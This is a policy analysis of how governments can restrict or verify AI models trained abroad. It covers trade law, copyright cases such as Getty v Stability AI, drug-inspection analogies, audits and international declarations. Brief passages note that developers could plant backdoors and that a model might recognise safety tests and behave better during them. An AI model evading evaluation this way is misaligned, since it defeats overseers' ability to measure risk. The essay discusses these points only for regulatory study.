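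B could also ignore the WTO and retaliate on its own, and a large country's threats might deter A more than any ruling. Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974 lets the American government impose tariffs in response to foreign policies that it thinks burden American commerce. In July 2026, American lawmakers urged President Trump to use it against the EU's Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026). Trump responded by promising to investigate the EU (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

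None of those threats concerned AI training, but a ban that excluded leading American models would be an obvious target. The tariffs could also fall on unrelated goods, such as A's wine. In June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*.

The United States used Section 301 in November 2026 to propose tariffs on 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity, with a rate of up to 15% for the EU, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026). Retaliating without the WTO's permission can break WTO rules. A WTO panel ruled in 2020 that American Section 301 tariffs on China had done so, but the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few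 members to hear the case.

### How each form of import would probably fare

A has the most legal freedom over hosted models. If its schedule contains no relevant commitment, it can probably keep the ban as long as it treats all foreign countries alike. If it has made a full commitment on data processing, a flat ban would probably fail. The developer keeps control of a hosted model, so B could propose several alternatives that restrict trade less. A law that also admitted models after a good audit or behavioural test would probably survive.

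The outcome is hardest to predict for downloaded weights, because nobody knows which agreement applies. If the weights count as a service, A has the same freedom as with hosted models, but if they count as a good, A has to defend its ban whatever its schedule contains. Its necessity argument is stronger than for a hosted model, since nobody can recall a downloaded file. A would still need better evidence that penalising the reasoning makes models dangerous, so a flat ban would probably fail today, though more narrowly than a ban on hosted models.

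A ban on the robot is the most open to legal challenge, because the obligations on goods apply automatically and inspectors can test how the robot behaves. A would do best to adopt a robot safety standard that treats penalised reasoning as a reason for closer inspection. A could then refuse a robot that failed the inspection, or whose maker wouldn't provide the evidence needed to complete it, without proving that every model trained in B's way is unsafe.

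## Where have governments already tried to reach training done elsewhere?

Governments have tried hardest to control training abroad through copyright law. Developers normally have to copy books, articles or pictures to train a model on them, and countries disagree about whether that needs permission. Wolters Kluwer's *From TRIPS to Training Data* puts Japan at the permissive end. A company there may copy works to analyse them, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy their content, and owners can't opt out. The EU allows commercial copying for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) unless the owner has reserved the right. American courts have ruled differently in different cases.

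A developer can therefore do its copying in Japan and sell the finished model in Europe. In *Location Is All You Need*, Rättzén (2024) calls this a loophole in the international copyright system, though he had not yet seen any developer move its training to exploit it.

### Why copyright stops at the border

Copyright is a set of national rights, each covering what people do in one country. When an owner sues, the court applies the law of the country for which the owner claims protection. In one European case, an Austrian photographer sued a German organisation in Austria for showing her pictures on its website. The Austrian court could hear the case because people in Austria could open the site, but it could rule only on the damage done in Austria.

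*Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) applies this to AI with an example from the German scholar Alexander Peukert. A company trains a model entirely in Japan and then offers it in the EU. A European copyright owner who had opted out of data mining sues. A European court might not be able to hear the case, because the copying happened in Japan. If it could, it would apply Japanese law to the copying and would probably find nothing unlawful.

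### Recital 106

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy that covers owners' opt-outs. Recital 106 extends this duty to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it copied the works used in training. The stated reason is to stop developers from gaining a competitive advantage in Europe by training under lower copyright standards elsewhere.

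Quintais objects first that recitals explain a law and can't add duties to it. The binding article requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which doesn't cover copying in Japan. On his reading, a company that trained lawfully in Japan has already complied, and a recital can't overturn a basic principle of a separate field of law.

Quintais also rejects two arguments for linking training done elsewhere to Europe. Some scholars would apply the duty whenever a developer collected material from servers in the EU. But large websites keep copies on servers around the world to load faster, so it may be unclear which one a crawler reached, and the EU's Court of Justice has refused to base jurisdiction on a server of uncertain location. Others say copying is an essential step towards a product sold in Europe, so European law should cover the whole process. Quintais answers that copyright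 law treats making copies and offering a finished model as separate acts.

Even if recital 106 binds developers, ignoring it would breach the AI Act without infringing copyright. The AI Office could fine the developer, but authors could only complain to the office, not sue under the Act.

Quintais wrote his paper for the Lisbon Council, a think tank that received support for the project from Meta and Google, though he states that he worked independently. His argument is convincing on whether training in Japan infringes European copyright, but less convincing on whether the EU may make respect for opt-outs a condition of sale. Some of the scholars he cites read the recital that way, and the EU could impose such a condition without treating the copying as if it took place in Europe. He is right, however, that if the EU wanted this condition, it should have put it in an article rather than a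 recital.

### The European Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a resolution passed on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, calls for a much stronger rule. EU copyright law would apply to every generative model or system placed on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and models that don't comply would be barred from that market.

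The resolution is a non-binding request to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission promises to review the copyright directive and look at ways to strengthen owners' position, but it doesn't respond to the paragraph on training abroad. For now it relies on existing measures, such as the code of practice. Signatories of the code have promised to use crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. A company that uses one crawler for all its models may well keep that promise wherever it trains.

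In the resolution, the Parliament wants developers to provide an itemised list of the protected works they used. Its most useful idea is that if a developer doesn't fully meet its transparency duties, courts would presume that it had used the work in dispute unless it could show otherwise. A developer that lost would also pay the owner's reasonable legal costs.

Under this presumption, the difficulty of inspecting a model would count against the developer. The developer couldn't use the weights to prove that it hadn't trained on a particular novel, so it would need records made during training, such as the data fingerprints that Liu and Sharma's system stores. The presumption would give developers a strong reason to keep such records, but an honest developer whose records were incomplete might be unable to disprove a false claim.

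Wolters Kluwer thinks the proposal could lead to a dispute at the World Trade Organization, partly under TRIPS, the WTO's intellectual-property agreement. TRIPS requires members to treat foreigners as well as their own nationals. That argument looks weak, because the rule protects foreign owners of rights, and the complaint here would come from a foreign developer that had used other people's works. The objections under services law are more serious and are much the same as for any other ban based on training.

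Political resistance is also likely. *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper from the American technology trade association CCIA, urges the US government to treat restrictive foreign copyright rules as non-tariff barriers and to write copyright exceptions for data mining into trade agreements, both of which would benefit CCIA's members.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

An English case has tested whether ordinary copyright law applies to an imported model. Stability AI trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of images from the internet, including many from the photo agency Getty Images. Getty sued in London in 2023.

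Getty's simplest claim was that Stability had copied its photographs during training. Stability didn't deny the copying but said none of it had happened in the United Kingdom. Getty had reason to doubt this, because some of Stability's staff and contractors worked there. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Getty struggled to work out what had happened where, partly because Stability had kept limited records. Stability's witnesses then gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training had run on cloud servers outside the country, and Getty dropped the claim at the end of the trial. In the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge insisted that her order record how the claim had ended, so that nobody could later suggest a court had ruled on it.

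Getty could show that Stability had used its pictures for training, which is often the hardest thing to prove, but it still lost the claim because it couldn't show where the training took place. A law that covers only training within the country therefore leaves copyright owners dependent on the developer's records even to establish where a model was trained.

Getty's other argument did not depend on where Stable Diffusion was trained. British law forbids a business to import an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". The definition includes an imported article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had taken place in the United Kingdom. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy when it arrived, because training it had involved copying Getty's pictures, which would have been unlawful in Britain.

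Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this in November 2025. Taylor Wessing (2026) explains that she accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights could in principle count. But Getty had conceded that the model had never stored copies of its pictures. The judge held that an infringing copy must first be a copy, and that the rules on imports cover trade in copies, not in other things made by a process that involves copying. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, she wrote that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learnt in training.

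The High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, calling the point novel and important. Getty's main ground of appeal is that she gave too little weight to the statute's words about how an imported article was made, according to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026.

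If Getty wins, British law will already contain something close to a market-access condition on training. A court would have to decide whether the training would have infringed copyright had it happened in Britain, which no British court has yet had to do. A developer that kept its weights on foreign servers could still argue that it had imported nothing, because its British customers would receive only the model's outputs.

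If Getty loses, the ruling may matter less for models that memorise their training data. Getty's decisive concession about stored copies would be much harder to make about Llama 3.1 70B, from which researchers extracted almost a whole Harry Potter book. A week after the High Court's judgment, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies inside those models. On that view, a copyright owner can sue over what the finished model contains, so where it was trained matters much less.

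The case also shows how slow private lawsuits are. By the December 2025 hearing, Stability had retired every version of the models in dispute.

### Borrowing from patent law

Patent law once had a similar loophole. Suppose a company has a British patent on a method of making a dye. A rival uses the method in a country where the company has no patent, then ships the dye to Britain. For a long time, the patent owner often had no claim, because the rival had used the method only abroad. The United States, Britain and many other countries closed this loophole by making it an infringement to import a product made by a patented process.

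Rättzén suggests doing the same for AI. Under his sample clause, anyone who places a model on a country's market would be liable if developing the model had involved the automated use of works protected there without permission, "irrespective where such automated use took place". Each country could add its own exemptions. The unlawful act would be the sale, which takes place within the country, so the clause would fit the territorial principle better than a claim that foreign copying broke domestic law.

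He acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Countries broadly agree that people should respect valid patents, but they don't agree that training on protected works is wrong. Patent treaties also expressly allow laws on imported products made by a patented process. The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, has no similar provision for copyright laws and may implicitly forbid such a law, so he thinks countries may have to amend the treaties before passing one. This obstacle wouldn't apply to a safety rule, such as a ban on selling models whose written reasoning the developer had penalised in training, though the rule would still have to satisfy trade law.

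If several countries adopted clauses like Rättzén's but with different exemptions, a developer that wanted to sell one model everywhere would have to satisfy all of them. Rättzén worries that this could become unmanageable and notes that Brazil was already considering a bill that would apply its data-mining rules to foreign training.

The comparison also depends on identifying the product. With dye this is easy, because the importer sells what the process makes. British law covers a product "obtained directly" by the patented process. American law stops applying if later processing materially changes the product, or if the product becomes a trivial part of something else. American law may not cover model weights, since in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003) a federal appeals court limited it to physical goods and excluded information. The table compares how a patent-style rule and Rättzén's clause might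 treat the different products of a training run.

| What reaches the market | Patent-style rule | Rättzén's sample clause |
|---|---|---|
| The original weights, as a download | Covered only if the rule extends to digital files | Covered |
| Access to weights on a foreign server | Doubtful, because the weights never arrive | Covered, if offering access counts as placing the model on the market |
| A fine-tuned version | Probably covered after light changes; arguable after heavy retraining | Probably covered |
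| A model distilled from the first one's outputs | Doubtful, because it comes from a separate training run | Unclear, because its developer may have copied only the outputs |
| A picture or text that the model generates | Probably too remote | Not covered |

The last row is awkward for copyright owners. Rättzén observes that the main threat to their income is the model's output, which competes with their work but usually doesn't copy it. A ban on selling the model would address that harm only indirectly. A safety rule is concerned with how the model will behave, so the model itself is the natural product to regulate.

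Patent law partly solves the problem of proving how something was made. TRIPS sets out two situations in which a defendant may have to prove that it used a different process, and a country must adopt at least one: the product is new, or the defendant probably used the patented process and the patent owner could not determine the process despite reasonable efforts. US law requires both a substantial likelihood that the patented process was used and a reasonable effort to find out. Courts must also consider the defendant's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

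The American rule would transfer quite well to training data. An author could show a substantial likelihood of use if a model recited their book at length, or if their website had recorded visits from the developer's crawler. The developer would then have to open its records or lose the case. This is fairer than the Parliament's presumption, which would apply whenever the developer had not been fully transparent, even if nothing suggested that it had used the particular work.

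The burden-shifting rule would transfer badly to training methods. A chemist can sometimes tell from traces of impurities which route a manufacturer took, so the owner of a process patent often has some evidence to start with. A model's weights don't show whether its developer scored the written reasoning. Unless an employee came forward, a regulator would usually have no evidence of a substantial likelihood that the method was used, and the burden would not shift. The regulator would have to require the records from every seller in advance.

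Patent owners also have a financial reason to investigate and sue. Rättzén points out that an author whose book is one of a billion works in a training set has a tiny stake in the model and, in many countries, could expect only nominal damages. Nobody owns a right to have models trained safely, so a public body would have to bring every case.

### Pigs, and what American states can do

American states face a similar question when they regulate goods from other states. In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of pork from pigs, or the offspring of pigs, kept in pens too small to turn around in freely. The ban applies wherever the farm is. California eats about 13% of the country's pork and produces very little, so farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

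Pork producers challenged the law and lost in the Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). They conceded that California did not favour its own farmers, but argued that the Constitution almost always forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control business in other states. All nine justices rejected a rule that broad. Many ordinary state laws affect how people behave elsewhere, and a company that chooses to sell in a state must normally obey that state's law.

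The producers' other argument was that Proposition 12 burdened interstate trade far more than it benefited Californians. It failed five to four, and the majority disagreed about why. Three of the five thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. The other two thought judges could sometimes weigh such things, but that the producers hadn't shown a substantial burden.

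So California could probably ban the sale of models trained in a way it considers dangerous, as long as the ban treated developers inside and outside the state equally. *Ross* also weakens one argument that the Justice Department's task force on state AI laws could make, that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

The narrow vote leaves some risk that a court would strike down a state's training rule, and that risk depends on which stage of training the rule covers. A post-training rule costs relatively little to follow in one state alone, but a rule about pre-training data could force a developer either to do a second frontier training run or to change the model it sells to the whole country. Either would be a heavier burden than separating two supplies of pork. Six of the nine justices in *Ross* were willing in principle to weigh burdens against benefits, so a challenger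 with stronger evidence of cost might win.

*Ross* concerned a ban on sales, so it gives less support to a state that tries to regulate training directly, especially if the developer does no business there. Congress can also override a sales ban that the Constitution would otherwise allow, as a federal statute did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. The preemption bills in Congress could do the same to state AI laws.

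California can't tell the size of a pig's pen from the meat, so it relies on certifiers who visit farms. Pens are easier to check than AI training would be, because a certifier in Iowa can measure a pen with a tape and the farmer has few secrets to protect. A certifier of training would have to read confidential code and data, and know that the developer had shown all of it.

### Restrictions on Chinese models

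Governments have been much quicker to restrict foreign models on security grounds. In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, Texas and Australia banned the company's products from government devices. Italy's data-protection authority asked DeepSeek, among other things, what data it had trained on, but the order that followed concerned the company's handling of Italian users' personal information.

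The Republican chairs of two House committees now want to go further. On 20 November 2026, they published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies like these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

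These restrictions depend on where a model comes from. The chairs' proposal would exclude a Chinese developer's model from federal contracts even if the developer had let auditors inspect its whole training run and they had found nothing wrong. An American developer that had used the same data and methods could keep selling.

Some of the fears behind the restrictions concern training. A developer could plant a backdoor or teach a model to repeat its government's views. A government that can't check for such things may use the developer's nationality as a rough substitute, on the theory that a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse an order from Beijing. Using nationality this way is more reasonable for a defence contractor than for a restaurant-delivery app. But nationality is a poor guide to careful training in general, since American developers have also made training mistakes that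 they failed to notice for months.

A rule about which country a model comes from is easier to enforce than a rule about how it was trained. If an American company fine-tunes a published Chinese model and sells it under a new name, a test of whether one model was derived from another will probably find the connection, though it would miss a model distilled from the Chinese one. Legislators would still have to decide how much retraining makes a model American.

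Origin rules also do nothing to improve training abroad. The revised American shrimp ban gave foreign crews a reason to fit turtle excluder devices. But a Chinese developer cannot qualify for American federal work by training its models more carefully.

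## What can a regulator do when it cannot check foreign training?

Drug regulators have a similar problem with imports, because a badly run factory can produce medicine that looks good. A laboratory destroys each vial it tests, so it can test only a sample. If one vial in 1,000 is contaminated and the laboratory tests 20, it has about a 2% chance of finding a contaminated one. Manufacturers therefore have to prevent contamination while they make the drug.

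Tests can also miss a contaminant they were not designed to detect. In 2008 American officials linked dozens of deaths to heparin, a blood thinner, made with a contaminated ingredient from China. The contaminant resembled heparin closely enough to pass the standard tests. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never inspected the Chinese plant because it had confused the plant with another that had a similar name.

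### Inspecting foreign drug factories

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug is "adulterated" if its maker didn't follow good manufacturing practice, even if nobody finds anything wrong with the drug itself. Good manufacturing practice includes rules on hygiene, equipment and batch records. Foreign plants that supply the American market have to follow it too.

US law lets the FDA refuse an imported shipment if it appears adulterated from the examination of samples "or otherwise", so the FDA can act on a bad inspection alone. It publishes import alerts, which list companies whose products officials may detain without testing. A listed company has to show that it has fixed the problem. Since 2012 a drug has also counted as adulterated if the factory's owner delays or refuses an inspection, so the FDA doesn't have to prove what happened in a factory it couldn't enter. Baker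 and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could likewise make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself.

The FDA's enforcement is weaker than the law allows. According to *Drug Safety* (2024), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, 58% of registered drug plants were overseas in 2023. That fiscal year the FDA carried out 621 inspections abroad and 444 at home, 36% fewer in total than in 2019. This was roughly one inspection for every four of the more than 4,000 plants it has to cover.

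Foreign inspections may also reveal less. Earlier work in GAO's *Drug Safety* series found that the FDA generally announced them up to 12 weeks in advance, while domestic ones were almost always unannounced. Investigators also relied on translators supplied by the plant. The FDA has tried unannounced foreign visits, but in January 2025 it was still evaluating the interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing. The FDA is also short of inspectors. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *A Shortage of Inspectors Curtailing FDA Inspections* reports that 16% of positions in the main pool of investigators were vacant in June 2024, up from 9% in November 2021, and a new inspector can take two to three years to train.

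An AI regulator would have far fewer sites to visit than a drug inspector, since only a handful of companies train frontier models, but most of the other differences favour the drug inspector. An inspector can watch a factory make its next batch of a drug, whereas a developer pre-trains a model once, so an inspector who arrives afterwards has only records to examine. Drug makers also know much better than AI developers which practices lead to a safe product. Britain's AISI wrote in November 2026 that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Customs officers can also hold a drug shipment at the border, but they cannot do the same with a model that is downloaded.

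The closest match for AI is probably the FDA's preapproval inspection, in which investigators check the manufacturing records behind an application before the drug goes on sale. The FDA may skip the inspection if the plant has already passed one for a similar or more complex product. An AI regulator could likewise inspect a developer's training process once and then allow several models made the same way onto the market, but a new training method would need a new inspection.

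### Statements and audits

A regulator that can't send its own inspectors abroad has at least five options.

| Option | Evidence needed | Who has to prove what | How a dishonest developer would fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement, with penalties for lying | A statement signed by a named executive | The regulator has to prove that it is false | Well, unless an employee reports the lie |
| Audit by a licensed third party | An auditor's report based on the developer's records | The developer has to obtain a clean report | Badly if its records show the breach; better if it can hide them or choose a lenient auditor |
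| Sale only with a verifiable training transcript | Commitments made during training, and spot checks | The developer has to prove how it trained the model | Badly if it faked much of the declared run; better if it hid a second run |
| Stricter tests or liability for models of unproven history | The model itself or, for liability, proof of harm | The developer has to prove the model's history to get lighter treatment | It bears extra costs, but its model may still pass the tests |
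| Mutual recognition | A certificate from the developer's home regulator | The developer has to satisfy its home regulator | As well as the weakest recognised regulator allows |

Sworn statements cost little and need no new technology. They can also make individuals accountable. American chief executives, for example, must certify their companies' accounts and can go to prison for up to 20 years if they wilfully certify a false report. But a regulator that knows nothing about a model's training will rarely discover a lie without help from a company insider.

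This has worked for medicines. In 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former manager at the Indian drug company Ranbaxy, told the FDA that the company had fabricated data about its drugs. In 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy products. In 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to crimes that included making false statements, and Ranbaxy agreed to pay $500 million, of which Thakur received about $48 million. American officials could punish misconduct in Indian factories because Ranbaxy sold its drugs in the United States. But the case took eight years, and most AI models would be obsolete long before then.

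The chance of exposure depends on how many people know about the lie. Suppose 40 employees know, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 33%

If rewards and legal protection raise each person's chance of reporting to 3%, the chance that at least one reports rises to 70%. If only five people know, it is 14% even at 3% each. Deterrence required a 20% chance of detection in the earlier example of a $500 million penalty, so whistleblowers would be enough in the first two cases but not when only five people know. But employees influence one another, and those in an authoritarian country may fear their own government more than they trust a foreign one's promise of protection.

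Audits depend less on an individual's conscience, but the developer's home government has to allow them. The United States has used access to its markets to overcome a similar refusal by China. For years China stopped American inspectors from examining the work of accounting firms that audited Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to end trading in a company's shares if inspectors couldn't examine its auditor for three years in a row. China agreed to inspections in August 2022, and the inspectors soon found serious faults in the audits they reviewed.

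The threat worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. An AI developer that earned little in the importing country would have much less reason to open its records. To avoid the weaknesses of foreign drug inspection, auditors of AI training should arrive at short notice and bring their own engineers and software. If the regulator chose the auditor and repeated a sample of audits itself, the developer would gain less by paying for a lenient audit.

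### Making the developer prove it

A government can go further and refuse any model whose developer doesn't prove how it was trained, much as American law presumes that goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labour until the importer proves otherwise. A verifiable training transcript would be the strongest proof, because the developer has to commit to its records during training.

A developer can't produce a training transcript for a model it has already trained, even if it trained the model carefully. A transcript law would therefore have to exempt existing models and give developers notice before their next training run. Researchers have tested the most practical transcript system only on models with up to 2 billion weights, so a requirement imposed today would probably exclude every frontier model. A government could start by requiring developers to submit hashes of their data and reward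 code during training, which would at least stop them rewriting those records later.

A regulator could take a gentler approach than a ban and allow models whose training it cannot check, but on stricter terms. Models from developers with audited training records would go through the ordinary tests, while other developers would have to submit their models to stricter tests or accept more liability. A law that offers this choice is also easier to defend under trade rules than a ban.

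A regulator could ask for a model to be tested for a dangerous behaviour in 300 trials when auditors have checked its training, and in 3,000 when nobody has. If the trials are independent and realistic, and the behaviour doesn't appear in 300 of them, the regulator can be about 95% confident that it occurs less than 1% of the time. If it doesn't appear in 3,000, the regulator can be equally confident that it occurs less than about 0.1% of the time. But if a model recognises the tests and behaves better in them, 3,000 trials may be no more informative than 300.

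Liability avoids this weakness because it depends on what the model does in real use. A court could presume that a developer with no training records was careless unless the developer proves otherwise. The victim would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and would need a defendant who could pay. The EU already makes most foreign developers of general-purpose models appoint a representative in Europe, but the representative need not be able to pay for a disaster. A government could also require insurance, which would give insurers their own reason to ask for training records, though they may refuse to cover the largest risks at any price.

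### Relying on another country's regulator

A regulator may not need to see foreign records itself if it trusts someone who has seen them. In 2012 the United States authorised the FDA to recognise inspections by foreign regulators that it judges capable of meeting American requirements. The FDA now has agreements to do this with European regulators, and in 2020 it began to recognise inspections they carried out outside Europe, in countries such as China and India. With some other regulators it has only confidentiality agreements, which let the two sides share information without having to accept each other's conclusions.

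The EU AI Act's *Recital 127* (2024) suggests a similar approach for AI. It encourages the Commission to negotiate agreements under which the EU would accept conformity assessments by foreign bodies that meet the same requirements as European ones. These assessments check that a product meets the Act's requirements.

The recital wouldn't solve the problem of frontier training by itself. Conformity assessment under the Act applies to high-risk systems such as recruitment software, and the Act has no equivalent procedure for general-purpose models. The EU would have to create one and then find foreign regulators that inspect training, of which there are few. The United States has no federal frontier law, and Chinese officials who review training data are partly enforcing censorship, so a European regulator couldn't treat their approval as proof of safety. AISI has the expertise, but its *Towards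 technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

Mutual recognition has a large advantage over the other options because the developer's data and code stay in its own country, where it probably has to show them to officials anyway. That would remove the strongest commercial objection to inspection. But a home regulator might go easy on an important national company. Officials from the importing country could reduce that risk by observing some inspections, and by suspending recognition if they found that the home regulator had missed obvious faults.

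### Could a club of countries set a minimum standard?

Several countries could agree on minimum rules for training, admit one another's models and set stricter conditions for models from elsewhere. The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar club for climate policy in 2015. He argued that voluntary agreements fail because countries can benefit from others' emissions cuts without making their own, so members should put tariffs on goods from non-members. For AI, the incentive to join would be easier access to members' markets.

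The European Parliament endorsed a version of this in its May 2026 resolution on AI and trade. It urged the Commission to pursue a "global minimum floor of protections" covering the most serious dangers, and said a smaller coalition of like-minded partners should move faster towards higher standards. The resolution didn't specify any rules about training.

A club of countries would find it easiest to agree on rules that secure model weights, require developers to keep training records, give auditors access and protect whistleblowers. Its members would struggle to agree on training methods, because there is little evidence about most of them. Even a modest standard would need enforcement, or countries whose developers cheated would gain an advantage over the rest.

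Membership is a harder problem, because most frontier computing is in the United States and China. A club without them would consist mainly of countries that buy frontier models rather than train them. Those countries would have some power as customers, especially if they included the whole EU. They would have less if the models they refused were much better than the ones they allowed, since their own companies would complain.

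### The Paris Call

France brought governments and companies together for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that six countries and ten companies had signed, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine governments, including Britain and Japan. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says the declaration remains open to new signers, which may explain the difference.

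The declaration refers directly to training only once, where developers promise mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Such mechanisms would be useful if an unreleased model began to attack other computers, but they don't affect how a developer trains a model that nobody needs to shut down.

Other promises in the declaration could extend to training. Developers are to follow safety standards "across the model lifecycle", under the oversight of national authorities and with independent evaluation. Each country's authorities establish or recognise the standards, so a signatory could use this wording to accept another country's training rules, but it could also comply without having any training rules. The declaration calls for urgent results on verification, but it doesn't require developers to keep training records or let anyone inspect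 them. Its promise on independent evaluation covers models, and applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

The governments also promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. This is the part most likely to expose bad training, provided that employees outside the signatory countries can use the channels safely. But the declaration is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, accepts its contents but says it will never work without regulators to follow up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*

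### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 he proposed that members of the G20 group of large economies sign a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit, during Britain's year as chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and AI should benefit the public.

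None of these is a specific rule about training, but Burnham's main worry is about how AI is developed. He fears that AI systems will soon build their successors with little or no human involvement. According to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), he wants human control "at every level" of AI development. The Straits Times lists "independent verification of development" among his principles.

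The Compact's reach into training will depend largely on what the independent experts are allowed to see. They could check whether a developer had followed a training rule if they were able to read reward code and training logs. With only the finished model and a company's risk report, they would mostly be checking the model's release. AISI is due to publish details of proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

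The G20 includes the United States and China, so the Compact could in theory bind the countries where developers train most frontier models. But the group works by consensus, so either country could also block or weaken the text. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Poorer countries, open weights and downloads

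Strict conditions on training could exclude developers in poorer countries even if they trained their models well. A startup in Nairobi might be unable to pay a licensed auditor, and it would gain nothing from mutual recognition if Kenya had no AI inspectorate. The European Parliament warns that the digital divide already risks making countries in the Global South more dependent on imported models. Exempting developers below the frontier would help most developers in these countries, though a threshold based on training compute would also exempt some capable models.

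Poorer countries can't afford to check the models they import. For medicines, the World Health Organization partly solves this problem by assessing drugs, inspecting the factories that make them, and publishing a list that countries with small regulators can use. The signers of the Paris Call agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which could serve a similar purpose if the findings included audits of training. Britain has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

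Open-weight developers differ greatly in how easily they could prove their training history. OLMo 2's public training data would give an auditor a good start. A company that publishes only the weights has revealed little more about its training than one that sells access to a hosted model. But even a very open developer might not have committed to its records during training, so a strict transcript rule could exclude research models that outsiders understand unusually well. A regulator could avoid some of these exclusions by accepting published data and code and re-running a sample of the training.

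Fine-tuned models are another difficulty. If a popular base model's training history is unproven, so is that of any model built on it. A small company that adapted one for medical records couldn't fix this by documenting its own work. The government would have to decide whether to refuse thousands of such products or test them as they are.

All these conditions work best on a developer that has something to lose in the importing country. A company that sells access to a hosted model loses revenue if a large market excludes it. One that gives its weights away may lose very little, and people can still download copies from elsewhere. A government can forbid hospitals, banks and its own departments to use the model, and can make cloud companies stop offering it. Those organisations have licences or contracts to protect, unlike a fraudster running the same weights on a home computer.
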